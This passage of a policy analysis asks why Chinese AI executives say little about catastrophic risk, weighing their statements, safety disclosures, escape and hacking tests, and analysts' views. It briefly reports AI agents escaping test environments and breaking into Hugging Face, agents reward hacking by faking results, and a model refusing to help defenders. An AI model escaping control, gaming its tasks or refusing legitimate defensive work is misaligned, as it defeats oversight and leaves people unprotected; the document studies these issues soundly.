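These four cases are much weaker evidence against a small risk of punishment. Four speakers in a row would escape about 6% of the time if the authorities punished half of all such speakers, but 98% of the time if they punished one in 200. Even a risk that small could silence a founder with billions to lose. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 600 unpunished speakers, and China doesn't have that many founders of leading AI companies.

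The authorities can also punish people quietly. Outsiders might not know if an official had telephoned Zhang Peng after he signed, or if Zhipu had lost a government contract. But Tang kept talking about self-improvement in the autumn, which suggests that no one had told Zhipu to drop the subject altogether.

Those who speak may also be safer than those who don't. Tang is both a founder and a Tsinghua professor, and in his letter he promised that Zhipu's AI would serve national strategy and help protect national security. He has some of the standing that lets scientists such as Andrew Yao warn about existential risk. Liang has no university post and reportedly needs permission to talk to the media, so he could be silent out of fear even if Tang has nothing to fear.

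Tang may also find it easier to talk about danger because he has progress to announce. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone that people in the industry worry about revealing their company's capabilities when they discuss safety. A founder who wants investors to know that a model has begun to improve the system it runs on doesn't have that reason to avoid mentioning the risks. A founder whose company is behind or hiding a breakthrough from competitors may prefer to say nothing.

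Tang's case is the clearest evidence against the idea that the heads of Chinese AI companies are all indifferent. Before Xi's speech, he wrote to his employees in Chinese that he most wanted to stress safety, and he pledged a large sum of money to it. Whether Zhipu spends the money will show more about how worried he is than another speech would.

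## What do the companies' safety practices show?

Chinese AI companies published very few safety test results before September 2026. Over the next three months, several of them reported new tests or safeguards, and two limited what their models could learn about hacking. Such work is better evidence than a speech of what a company cares about, because it takes engineers' time and computing power that could have gone into the next model.

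Companies may adopt safety practices because their leaders are worried about catastrophe, or only to satisfy the government or reassure customers abroad, who provide most of the labs' growth. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping hackers serves all three purposes. Tests for loss of control are better evidence that leaders are worried, because few customers are likely to ask for them and Chinese regulators have mostly focused on forbidden content.

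### How many models came with safety results?

The California research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. The nine are the companies described here, except that StepFun, another AI startup, replaces Huawei.

The table uses figures from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story. The two middle rows are calculated from the others by subtraction.

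| Published safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results for that model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results for that model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no results for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

The headline's 3.6% combines the first two rows, or 31 releases. Most of the safety results for these models were not available at launch, although Thorbecke described the models as "accompanied by" a safety report. The delay matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. If a company finds a serious problem in testing after it has published the weights, it can't take them back.

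Companies may have run tests without publishing the results, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. The authorities require a security assessment before many chatbots go on sale, so some models must have gone through checks that the public never saw.

The percentage is also a poor guide to the most powerful models, because it gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship. If four Chinese companies each released one new flagship in the autumn with full safety results, and nobody released anything else, the share would rise only from 3.6% to 4.1%.

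Still, the count shows that for five years Chinese companies could release hundreds of models without publishing safety results. Fear of the censors is a poor explanation, since officials themselves warn about AI-assisted hacking and a table of test scores attracts less attention than a speech. Companies might have feared that a bad score would bring an inspection at home or restrictions abroad. But the simplest explanation is that hardly anyone whose opinion mattered to them was asking for the results.

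### What changed in the autumn of 2026?

Thorbecke describes all the steps in the table except ByteDance's, which appears in Concordia AI's list of newsletter issues. The dates show when a step was first reported, which may be later than when the company took it.

| Company | Step | Reported by | Main danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages | 10 September | Probably misuse |
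| ByteDance | Set up a new safety department | 15 October | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| Tencent | Published an 81-page system card for Hy4, with outside tests | 1 December | Misuse, and possibly loss of control |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned a test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | 1 December | Loss of control |
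| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed | 1 December | Unclear |

Zhipu's staged release was in the news two days before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, so it wasn't a response to him. It came after Tang Jie's letter promising "extreme safety governance", so it is some evidence that Tang meant what he wrote.

#### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot was unusually frank about what it did to Kimi K3.1 Pro. It measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and then deliberately reduced it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the data should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a model that has learned to hack can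 still do so if someone removes the refusals. But a determined user could use new data to teach K3.1 Pro to hack.

By taking this step, Moonshot gave up part of a commercial advantage, because a Chinese company can win customers by offering what American models refuse to do. People who defend computer networks need the same skills as people who attack them, so some of those customers are defenders. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American model refused to help with the defence, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 helped instead.

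But Moonshot also had a lot to gain from limiting its new model's hacking ability. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had bypassed a closed test environment in Britain in August and had already fuelled an American debate about whether Chinese open models were dangerous. China's minister of state security had warned of cyber threats in September. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes the announcement as coming amid growing fears of autonomous hacking. Five days after the announcement, Concordia AI was explaining China's new export controls on AI, so a company that wanted to keep publishing weights had good reason to show that its model was not a weapon.

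Reducing a model's hacking skills can also make loss of control less likely, since a model needs some of those skills to break out of a test environment. But Moonshot presented the change as a response to hacking, not to what K3 had done in Britain. Moonshot looks more like a company dealing with a danger everyone recognised than one whose leaders privately feared their own model.

#### Tencent's system card

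A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to publish the weights and system cards "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). The weights followed on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Thorbecke writes that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card.

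Tencent probably invited outsiders in by choice, though officials may have encouraged it in private. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society's collection, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable tester of frontier models in China. He found little public evidence that even this laboratory could legally demand access to a company's model before release.

Foreign customers are probably part of the reason. Publishing system cards is an American practice, and foreign developers who compare models expect one. Tencent had offered a preview of Hy4 through OpenRouter, a service that developers around the world use to rent models. Tencent's AI chief, Yao Shunyu, may also have brought the practice from OpenAI.

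That preview makes the card seem weaker evidence of caution. Tencent gave users free access to the preview before the end of September, more than a month before it promised a system card. The company may have tested the preview privately first, but the announcement described a test of usefulness, a blind comparison in which 163 experts judged the model on 203 engineering tasks.

The dangers Tencent emphasised were also the least controversial. Tencent announced a focus on "cybersecurity and biological safety", and *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company had limited the cybersecurity data used to train Hy4. Both areas concern what people might do with the model. The outside evaluations of "frontier risks" may also have covered loss of control, which that term often includes.

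#### DeepSeek's test for escape

DeepSeek commissioned the most revealing test, because it covered a danger that the company's leaders never mention in public. DeepSeek probably wasn't trying to reassure customers, since Liang Wenfeng has repeatedly passed up consumer business. Graylin describes the company as having no conventional business model and a valuation based partly on its status as a national champion.

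A desire to please the state is a more plausible motive. DeepSeek took money from a state AI fund in June 2026, and in September the government gave loss of control much more attention in its latest safety framework. Thorbecke reports that officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. A careful company might prepare for it early. But the framework was still voluntary, so a lab whose leaders thought the danger absurd would have had little reason to pay for this particular test.

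DeepSeek also works on related problems for ordinary engineering reasons. Concordia AI's October newsletter covered how the company deals with reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing the task properly. OpenAI's escaped agents did something similar. But reward hacking also makes a product worse, because programmers can't use an agent that fakes its results. A company can therefore do work that helps prevent loss of control without believing that loss of control could kill people.

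#### Closed models and delayed weights

Keeping a powerful model closed is not always a sign of caution. In July, leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. A customer who can't download a model has to rent it from Alibaba, which sells cloud computing.

Delaying the release of a model's weights is ambiguous in the same way. Tencent waited 16 days after launching Hy4, and Moonshot planned to wait up to 11 days after announcing K3.1 Pro. While a model runs only on the company's own servers, engineers can watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Rivals also can't offer a cheaper copy during that time. A company would show clearer evidence of concern if it found a problem and held the weights back past the promised date.

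### Tests that the public doesn't see

DeepSeek seems to have been interested in these risks before 2026. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks, including their ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results.

Secret tests like these would be strong evidence of concern, but the only evidence for them comes from one anonymous source, who may have wanted to make DeepSeek look responsible. The story also appeared in the month the government released the second version of its safety framework, so officials may have been asking companies about these dangers.

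The dangers of AGI never came up when Liang spoke to his investors in May 2026, and he may not think much about catastrophe himself. But the report suggests that people at his company were testing for it, and he presumably let them.

Companies also submit models for tests whose results outsiders can't trace back to them, so a company that does badly loses no customers. The main tester is CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, which works with the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body, to recruit companies. In July 2025, CAICT published evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. According to Jeff Ding's newsletter *ChinAI #351*, CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but most of the reported results are anonymous.

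State testing probably influences which risks companies work on. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape human control but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. A company following these findings would have worked on preventing misuse for hacking first, as Moonshot and Tencent did a year later.

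Official testers have since started to take loss of control more seriously. In February 2026 CAICT added it to its safety benchmark, along with deception and self-awareness in models, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. The first results were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, which Chinese regulators had long told companies to prevent. Regulators had only begun to ask whether agents refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, and many didn't do so reliably.

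### What have the companies promised?

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This commits Zhipu to stop under certain conditions, a promise no Chinese executive has volunteered in a speech.

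In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge organised by the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for serious threats, be open about what the models could and couldn't do, and set up safety teams. Thirteen companies made further commitments about AI agents in February 2026.

Pledges like these are weak evidence of what executives privately believe. A worried executive would sign, but so would an unworried one who wanted to stay on good terms with an alliance that works closely with a government think tank. If 16 companies had signed and one had publicly refused, the refusal would have been more informative than the 16 signatures combined.

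Whether the companies kept their promises matters more. SemiAnalysis's count suggests they were slow to become more open, but it covers releases from as far back as 2021, and the published figures don't separate those that came after the pledge. Tencent released its system card, the kind of document the domestic pledge seemed to call for, almost two years after that pledge.

### Are the models becoming safer?

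Concordia AI tests models itself, so its results don't depend on what companies choose to publish. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduces Concordia AI's monitoring platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

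In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is to be expected if developers mostly respond to customers and regulators, who can easily see when a chatbot explains how to make a poison. A model's tendency to deceive testers is harder to notice and loses a company few sales.

But these trends cover the whole industry, so they can't show that Chinese leaders care less about loss of control than American leaders do. If anything, they suggest that progress is slow even where leaders often talk about the danger.

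Concordia AI's finding in August that risks had risen severalfold is consistent with the improvement in safeguards. Suppose one model can do 20 of the 100 dangerous tasks in a test but refuses 60% of those, so it completes eight. Its successor can do 60 but refuses 80% of them, so it completes 12 and is more dangerous despite its better safeguards. A company can therefore honestly report that its safety work is improving while its models become riskier, and an executive who looks only at refusal rates might see no reason to worry.

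Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models for signs of loss of control and found that its basic building blocks were already present and measurable. This result makes it harder for Chinese developers to argue, as Huawei's Eric Xu did, that perhaps only Americans can perceive the risk.

### Safety as a rule to follow

Graylin's conversations at WAIC in July 2026 are the best evidence of what people in Chinese labs thought shortly before the autumn changes. The labs treated safety mainly as compliance, gave loss of control little priority, and found the existing rules burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators described safety as mainly security and control over information, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse received little attention.

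These were informal conversations with people he doesn't name, at a conference full of officials, and some may have given him the approved view of safety. But they complained to him, a foreign visitor, about government rules and criticised American export controls, so they would probably also have told him if they thought the rules ignored a risk of catastrophe. His finding therefore suggests low concern more than hidden fear, at least among the people he met.

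Tang, who had written his letter the week before, is an exception. Several of the people Graylin met also supported, unprompted, an international standard for safety tests modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They may have wanted rules that applied to their American rivals too, but this was more than Chinese regulations required of them.

If Graylin is right, the autumn measures are roughly what one would expect from companies that saw official priorities changing. Xi spoke about human control in July, the new framework followed in September, and by December several companies had taken safety measures. Compliance explains this timing well, but it explains less well why Tencent apparently chose to have outsiders test its model, or why DeepSeek tested for a danger that Chinese law did not yet hold companies responsible for.

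Several labs blamed American policy for their priorities, telling Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety it would let them have more chips, since a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut corners. The argument has some merit, because thorough testing uses the same scarce machines as training, but a lab still decides how to divide what it has. Moonshot says it used substantially more computing power to train K3.1 Pro by trial and error than it had for K3, according to Maier, and it still found enough to measure the model's hacking skills and reduce them.

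## How have Carnegie, Concordia AI and others read the evidence?

Researchers of Chinese AI policy disagree about how seriously China takes catastrophic risk. Most have studied scientists and officials, who leave more of a public record than company heads. Their work still helps in judging why executives say little, because it shows who else was talking about catastrophe and how much official support a worried founder would have had for speaking up.

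### Carnegie on scientists and officials

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found mounting evidence that China shared Western fears of extreme risks from AI, and traced their spread from scientists to the government. In 2021 Gao Wen, the laboratory director who would call AI development "paramount" in December 2026, co-wrote a paper warning that without countermeasures, self-improving AGI would "inevitably be catastrophic". The same year, an expert committee at the science ministry wrote that AI should always be under human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also covered food, medicines and biosecurity. Sheehan took this grouping as a sign that the leaders meant large threats to public safety, not chatbot content.

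This history slightly weakens the case that political constraint keeps executives quiet. A founder could have quoted Xi's initiative on human control almost three years before Xi raised the subject at WAIC. Because the initiative was a short document on international governance, it offered less political cover than the speech, but it offered more than diplomats' remarks and technical frameworks did.

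Sheehan says little about executives, but one remark suggests another reason for their silence. He writes that technology executives often dominate American debates about AI policy, while Chinese business leaders lack the "eagerness or ability" to shape public debate. In China, academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy, so a Chinese founder may see warnings about AI as a professor's job. Sheehan doesn't say whether eagerness or ability matters more, so founders may be silent because they don't care about the subject or because the political system keeps them from speaking.

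He does mention one serving company head, Zhipu's Zhang Peng, who joined Chinese and Western scientists in signing a statement on red lines for AI development in Beijing in March 2024. Zhang signed the call to ban superintelligence 19 months later, so that decision was not impulsive.

The main weakness of this approach is that people sign declarations and write policy documents for many reasons. Sheehan acknowledges that China may have signed the Bletchley Declaration mainly to avoid being left out of international rule-making. Scientists' views also change. By July 2024 Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao was calling for research to shift urgently towards safety.

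A year later, Sheehan and Singer studied the second version of the government-backed safety framework. The framework covers nearly 30 risks, but Sheehan and Singer could not tell how the Party ranked them. They concluded that China still gave more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks, "in both rhetoric and practice".

The framework's drafters expected it to affect companies fairly soon. Four months after the first version, they had mapped out the technical standards needed to apply it. Ten days after the second, they invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. An analyst who follows these steps can see what companies will have to do before any executive mentions it. The documents can't show whether the companies that helped draft the framework were worried about AI or wanted a say in future rules.

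Carnegie's study of China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, includes more first-hand evidence. For *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that a small group of experts seemed genuinely concerned about catastrophe, and that the government probably supported them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

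The institute's modest setup supports that view. In June 2025 it appeared to have no budget or staff of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year. The Chinese institute's website seemed to exist only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues thought motivation to address catastrophic risk might be limited because China's leaders wanted AI to revive economic growth. They suggested that a serious incident could change this, and that one in a Chinese lab would probably trouble the leadership more than one at an American company whose products most Chinese people can't use.

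The study mentions companies mainly as signatories to commitments. MiniMax and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI joined the Seoul safety commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. So at least two of the nine companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, have promised internationally to set limits on risk. However, the interviews were about the institute and do not show what MiniMax's founder thinks.

### Concordia AI's view from Beijing

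Concordia AI is closer to the companies than Carnegie is. Its founder, Brian Tse, described its work in *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Concordia takes part in national standards committees, advises government bodies, helps leading labs write safety frameworks, and brings Chinese and foreign experts together at conferences.

Tse argued that China and the West share many concerns about AI. He cited the Party's 2024 call for oversight and a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI risks alongside natural disasters and threats to cybersecurity and biological security. He also cited a Politburo study session that April, at which Xi spoke of unprecedented risks. Local officials, investors and private companies learn from such sessions what the leadership considers important. Tse thought all this suggested that the government sees AI safety as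 more than controlling content.

Tse described companies differently. He said they discussed timelines for AGI far less than Western companies did, and cared more about technological self-sufficiency, practical applications and profit. He said some also hoped that open models would benefit poorer countries. This is close to the low-concern reading, and it comes from someone whose organisation works with Chinese labs. But Tse was describing what people in companies discuss, and he did not say what their founders fear.

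Concordia also publishes an annual survey, *State of AI Safety in China*. Tse said its researchers had counted about 31 Chinese groups that publish papers on AI safety. Concordia released the 2026 edition on 14 July, three days before Xi opened WAIC and a week before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. The survey was therefore too early to cover Xi's remarks at WAIC or the safety measures that companies adopted in the autumn. Concordia has covered those in its newsletter.

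Concordia staff who sit on standards committees can learn which risks officials take seriously before a document comes out, and those who advise labs can see whether anyone there works on loss of control. But Concordia needs officials and companies to keep cooperating with it.

Concordia AI has still published unflattering findings. In *AI Safety in China #24*, it reported that a state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. After WAIC in 2025, its *Special Edition* said it was unclear how the government would carry out its new action plan on AI governance. The 2025 survey called the enforcement of AI rules "selective and uneven", according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail.

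Criticism of how a policy works is safer than criticism of Party control. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* analyses more than 60 pieces in mainland Chinese media about four Western essays on advanced AI. The pieces summarised the essays credibly and conveyed their urgency, but often avoided subjects such as Party control and competition between China and America, which gives some idea of where the limit lies. An organisation in Beijing could probably report a founder's fear of AI much more easily than a founder's fear of the government. So if Concordia doesn't mention political fear in the companies, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

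Concordia's mission may also influence what it emphasises. It wants countries to cooperate on AI safety, which is easier if foreigners believe China cares. Tse titled his Time article "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." The podcast's host later spent two weeks in China and made *Nathan Goes to China* for The Cognitive Revolution to challenge the common American claim that China doesn't care about AI safety. Others think this message makes the two countries sound too similar. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argued that China's idea of safe AI differs "in fundamental ways" from the one emerging abroad.

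### Two visitors to one conference

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo both attended WAIC in July 2026 and wrote about it in the same Asia Society collection, but came away with different impressions. Graylin talked to lab leaders and people close to the regulators, and found that the labs treated safety mainly as a compliance matter. Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year. He called Xi's comments on AI safety groundbreaking, and recalled a leading safety researcher joking that they "could have been written by me".

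Triolo was most impressed by the growth of Chinese safety institutions. He concluded that China had divided the work of an AI safety institute among several organisations, so foreign observers had been mistaken to spend two years asking where its institute was. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is building much of the infrastructure for testing advanced models, while Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing are working out which risks to test for. Triolo believes China has largely accepted that frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions.

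The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Graylin also noticed that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Triolo's evidence comes mostly from those institutions, not from the heads of commercial labs. Chinese safety researchers could have become much more worried without changing many minds at Alibaba or Moonshot.

Graylin and Triolo differ more sharply over the authorities. Graylin concluded that regulators were still concerned mainly with information and content, while Triolo thought the official meaning of *anquan* was starting to widen to include loss of control. Later events support Triolo's view, since the government's September framework and the November article in *Qiushi* both went further than earlier texts. But Graylin's view of the labs has held up fairly well, because most of their new safety measures came after official priorities had begun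 to change.

One of Graylin's conversations also shows the limits of interviewing lab leaders. They told him that they faced no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights, but that month Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials had met major technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's best models. Graylin thought the labs might not have heard about the plan, officials might still disagree about it, or it might be narrower than a general move to closed models. By late October China had new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI said these did not mean the end of open-weight models. The restriction seems to have been narrower than some feared, but some of the leaders Graylin met may also have known more than they told him.

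### When survival comes first

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) combines political constraint and low concern differently. Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that studies technological competition. Lee argues that Americans debate how to balance safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is about control and speed.

In Lee's account, the ministry of state security and the internet regulator want to keep AI from weakening the Party's command over information and society. The planning commission and the industry ministry want people and businesses to adopt AI quickly. A smaller community, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is concerned with frontier risks but appears to have much less power. Lee acknowledges that these groups overlap.

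Lee thinks a Chinese developer's most immediate worry is usually that breaking a rule, especially one on politically sensitive content, will damage the business. Catastrophe is a more distant problem, which a company struggling to survive politically and commercially will find hard to prioritize.

Lee's account differs from Yaqiu Wang's, in which founders have learned to leave the largest questions to the state. Lee argues that the pressure to obey other rules leaves little time to think about catastrophe, so nobody has to forbid or even discourage talk of it. For example, regulators could suspend a company's chatbot this month over a political answer, while nobody has set a deadline for testing whether its model might escape human control. If the company had ten safety engineers, a sensible manager would assign them all to content filters. After two years of such decisions, hardly anyone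 there would know much about loss of control, and the chief executive would have little to say about it.

The mechanism is plausible, but the differences between companies don't fit it well. If it explained the silence, the companies with the least money and attention to spare would say the least about catastrophe. Yet Zhipu, a young company that depends on its models, has said more than Alibaba or Tencent, which can afford large safety teams. Tang Jie wrote his letter two days after Zhipu raised about $4 billion, when survival was presumably less of a worry, but Zhang Peng had signed the red lines statement more than two years earlier. American labs also compete fiercely, but some of them warn of catastrophe. Lee could reply that those labs face only the commercial half of the pressure.

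Lee describes the companies' safety work as real, citing their pledges and DeepSeek's reported internal tests. But the article includes no interviews with executives or figures on how companies divide their safety budgets, so the claim about their priorities is an inference. Data on how many engineers work on content rules and how many on loss of control would test it directly.

State control could also reduce concern by reassuring people. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a republished New York Times report, says AI doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. It suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. Tse cited a survey in which the Chinese public thought AGI might pose an existential risk but wanted it developed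 anyway because they considered the risks largely controllable.

An executive who trusts the state this much would have no concerns to hide. But the trust may be misplaced, particularly for open-weight models, because Beijing can't switch off copies running in other countries.

### What divides the analysts?

The table compares the main readings. "Concern" means concern about catastrophic risk.

| Analyst | Period | Main evidence | Who shows concern | What it says about companies |
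|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | 2020 to August 2024 | Speeches, research papers and Party documents | Scientists, and increasingly officials | They publish little safety research |
| Singer and colleagues | Up to June 2025 | Interviews and documents | A small group of experts | Some have signed commitments |
| Sheehan and Singer | Autumn 2025 | The second safety framework | The government's technical advisers | Two helped with the framework |
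| Tse | 2025 | Policy documents and work with labs and officials | The leadership and scientists | They focus on applications and profit |
| Graylin | July 2026 | Conversations at WAIC | Some safety institutions | They treat safety as compliance |
| Triolo | July 2026 | Panels and meetings at WAIC | Safety institutions and Xi | They join discussions on safety |
| Lee | September 2026 | Official documents and company pledges | A community with little power | Survival comes first |

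Analysts find more concern when they look at scientists and safety institutions than when they look at companies. Whether they used documents or interviews explains less of the disagreement. Sheehan and Lee both relied heavily on documents, but Sheehan emphasised that concern was growing and Lee emphasised that it lacked power. Graylin and Triolo both talked to people at the same conference.

Tse, Graylin and Lee all suggest that catastrophe is a low priority for companies. Their agreement is some evidence for this, because they have different jobs and probably different biases. But they may have relied on some of the same public information and contacts, and a founder could still worry about catastrophe even if the company gives it low priority.

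The date of each assessment also matters. Singer and colleagues were writing soon after DeepSeek's R1 model had made Beijing more excited about AI and the Trump administration had turned away from AI safety. Sheehan and Singer's judgement that rhetoric favoured development was reasonable in October 2025, but it needs revising after Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article. Practice may not have changed as much, since China has kept its ambitious targets for adopting AI.

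Sheehan's work shows how official concern can grow without China adopting the American view of AI. In September 2026 he told Thompson that Xi thinks AI can help a huge number of industries, but added that this didn't mean the safety people were wrong. Two months later he stressed how strong *Qiushi*'s warning was.

### Has anyone studied the executives?

None of these analysts set out to study what the heads of Chinese AI companies privately believe. Graylin came closest, because he spoke to lab leaders, but he didn't name them or say how many he met. The Future of Life Institute tracks leaders' public statements.

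The more detailed work on individuals covers people other than executives. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three researchers, including Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who was already writing about advanced AI in 2015. *Topology of "China AI"* is based on a conversation with an anonymous engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, who scrolls through X each morning and joins debates on LessWrong. Some staff at Chinese companies are clearly familiar with American arguments about AI risk, and the mainland media report them too. Unfamiliarity with these arguments is therefore unlikely to explain the executives' silence, though they may well find the arguments unconvincing.

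A useful study would ask leaders at several companies the same questions in confidence, and ask them again after a major incident or a change in official policy. Concordia AI may be best placed to get candid answers because it already works with the labs, but it would risk that relationship if it published anything embarrassing. A foreign researcher could publish more freely, but executives would probably tell them less.

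## What policy follows from each reading?

Nobody has established why Chinese executives say so little about AI catastrophe, but governments that want safer AI still have to deal with Chinese companies. Official permission to speak would not lead a founder to warn of a danger they think is imaginary, and an alarming test result would change little for a founder who already believes in the danger but is afraid to say so.

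### Persuading the state

If the constraint reading is right, the people to persuade are officials in Beijing, because worried company heads need them to make it safe to act. Yaqiu Wang writes that Chinese AI companies are not independent in the way American ones are. She also expects Beijing to bring a more unified position to any negotiation than Washington, whose negotiators face pressure from an open debate at home.

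Government talks can help by giving companies an official reason to do safety work. If the two governments agreed to compare tests for loss of control, Chinese regulators would need results, and an engineer at Moonshot could study the subject because a ministry had asked for it. The AI Industry Alliance, which already collects safety pledges from Chinese companies, could also collect reports of near misses. Companies would report more if the authorities promised not to punish those that came forward promptly.

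Direct talks between American and Chinese company heads would probably need both governments' approval. *China and the US are Competing for AI Dominance* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that each country worries about what the other could do to it with AI. American companies face a legal risk even when they cooperate with each other. The Associated Press reported that in September, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, and claimed that Dario Amodei's essay had urged illegal cooperation.

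If Chinese executives say little because of political constraint, public appeals to them would be a mistake. A foreign official who praised Tang Jie as a secret ally, or urged Liang Wenfeng to speak out, could make them look like instruments of American policy.

### Evidence that Chinese labs can check

If executives say little because they aren't very worried, they need evidence of the risk before they need permission to discuss it. But many Chinese technologists distrust American warnings, so the source of that evidence matters a great deal.

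Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou thinks there is a 10% chance that current models pose a particular danger, and an American lab reports an alarming result. The engineer thinks American labs would publish such a result 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because alarm suits their interests. The report should raise the engineer's estimate only to about 14%. If the engineer instead ran the same test in-house, and trusted it to detect a real danger 90% of the time and to give a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none, an alarming result should raise the estimate from 10% to 50%.

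With these invented numbers, sharing a test has a much larger effect than sharing its conclusion. Incident reports are also more persuasive if they contain enough detail for others to reproduce what happened. Contact between researchers could correct specific misunderstandings. If a lab expects to borrow American safety work, for instance, American researchers could explain which problems remain unsolved.

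Some executives may see the evidence and still not worry. Beijing would then have to impose limits that they consider unnecessary. It has already regulated AI without needing company heads to agree that the rules were necessary. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a flexible system of compulsory registration and testing, supported by detailed technical standards. Regulators built it to control information, but have since used it to require labels on AI-generated content and to set strict rules for companion chatbots.

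### Customers, liability and misuse

If business culture explains the silence, talk of extinction is the wrong way to start a conversation. Graylin concluded from his meetings in Shanghai that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support from Chinese regulators. He thought proposals to stop bad actors from using AI in cyberattacks or to make biological or chemical weapons had better prospects. Even executives who have no view on superintelligence can see that their company would lose customers if criminals used its model to attack a hospital.

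Foreign customers have some influence because the labs' growth increasingly depends on them. They could refuse to buy a model unless it came with a system card and outside test results. Governments could also hold developers legally liable if they skip basic tests, although foreign courts may struggle to collect damages from a company in China. Liability is especially hard to apply to open-weight models, since a criminal can alter a downloaded copy and the developer may never find out. It might work better against cloud companies that host the models, because they can identify their customers and withdraw access.

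Buyers who want safer models have to offer something in return. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that shortly before the Wuzhen conference in November 2026, the American government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. A blanket ban may protect government data, but it gives DeepSeek no reason to test its models more thoroughly, because good results wouldn't win back the business. Microsoft, which has offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers, is better placed to set conditions.

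Customers would have less influence over DeepSeek than over most of its rivals, because Liang cares little about consumer products. Graylin describes the company as partly state-owned, so officials could press for safety work as shareholders as well as regulators. He also found that companies planning to expand abroad often resist selling shares to the state, because foreign customers may distrust a state-owned supplier. These companies should be among the most responsive to foreign buyers.

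### Chip controls and the timing of concern

If executives say little because Chinese models are not yet powerful enough to alarm them, concern will come late. American export controls on advanced chips may delay it further. The controls slow the development of dangerous models in China, but that also means Chinese developers will take longer to see alarming behaviour in their own labs.

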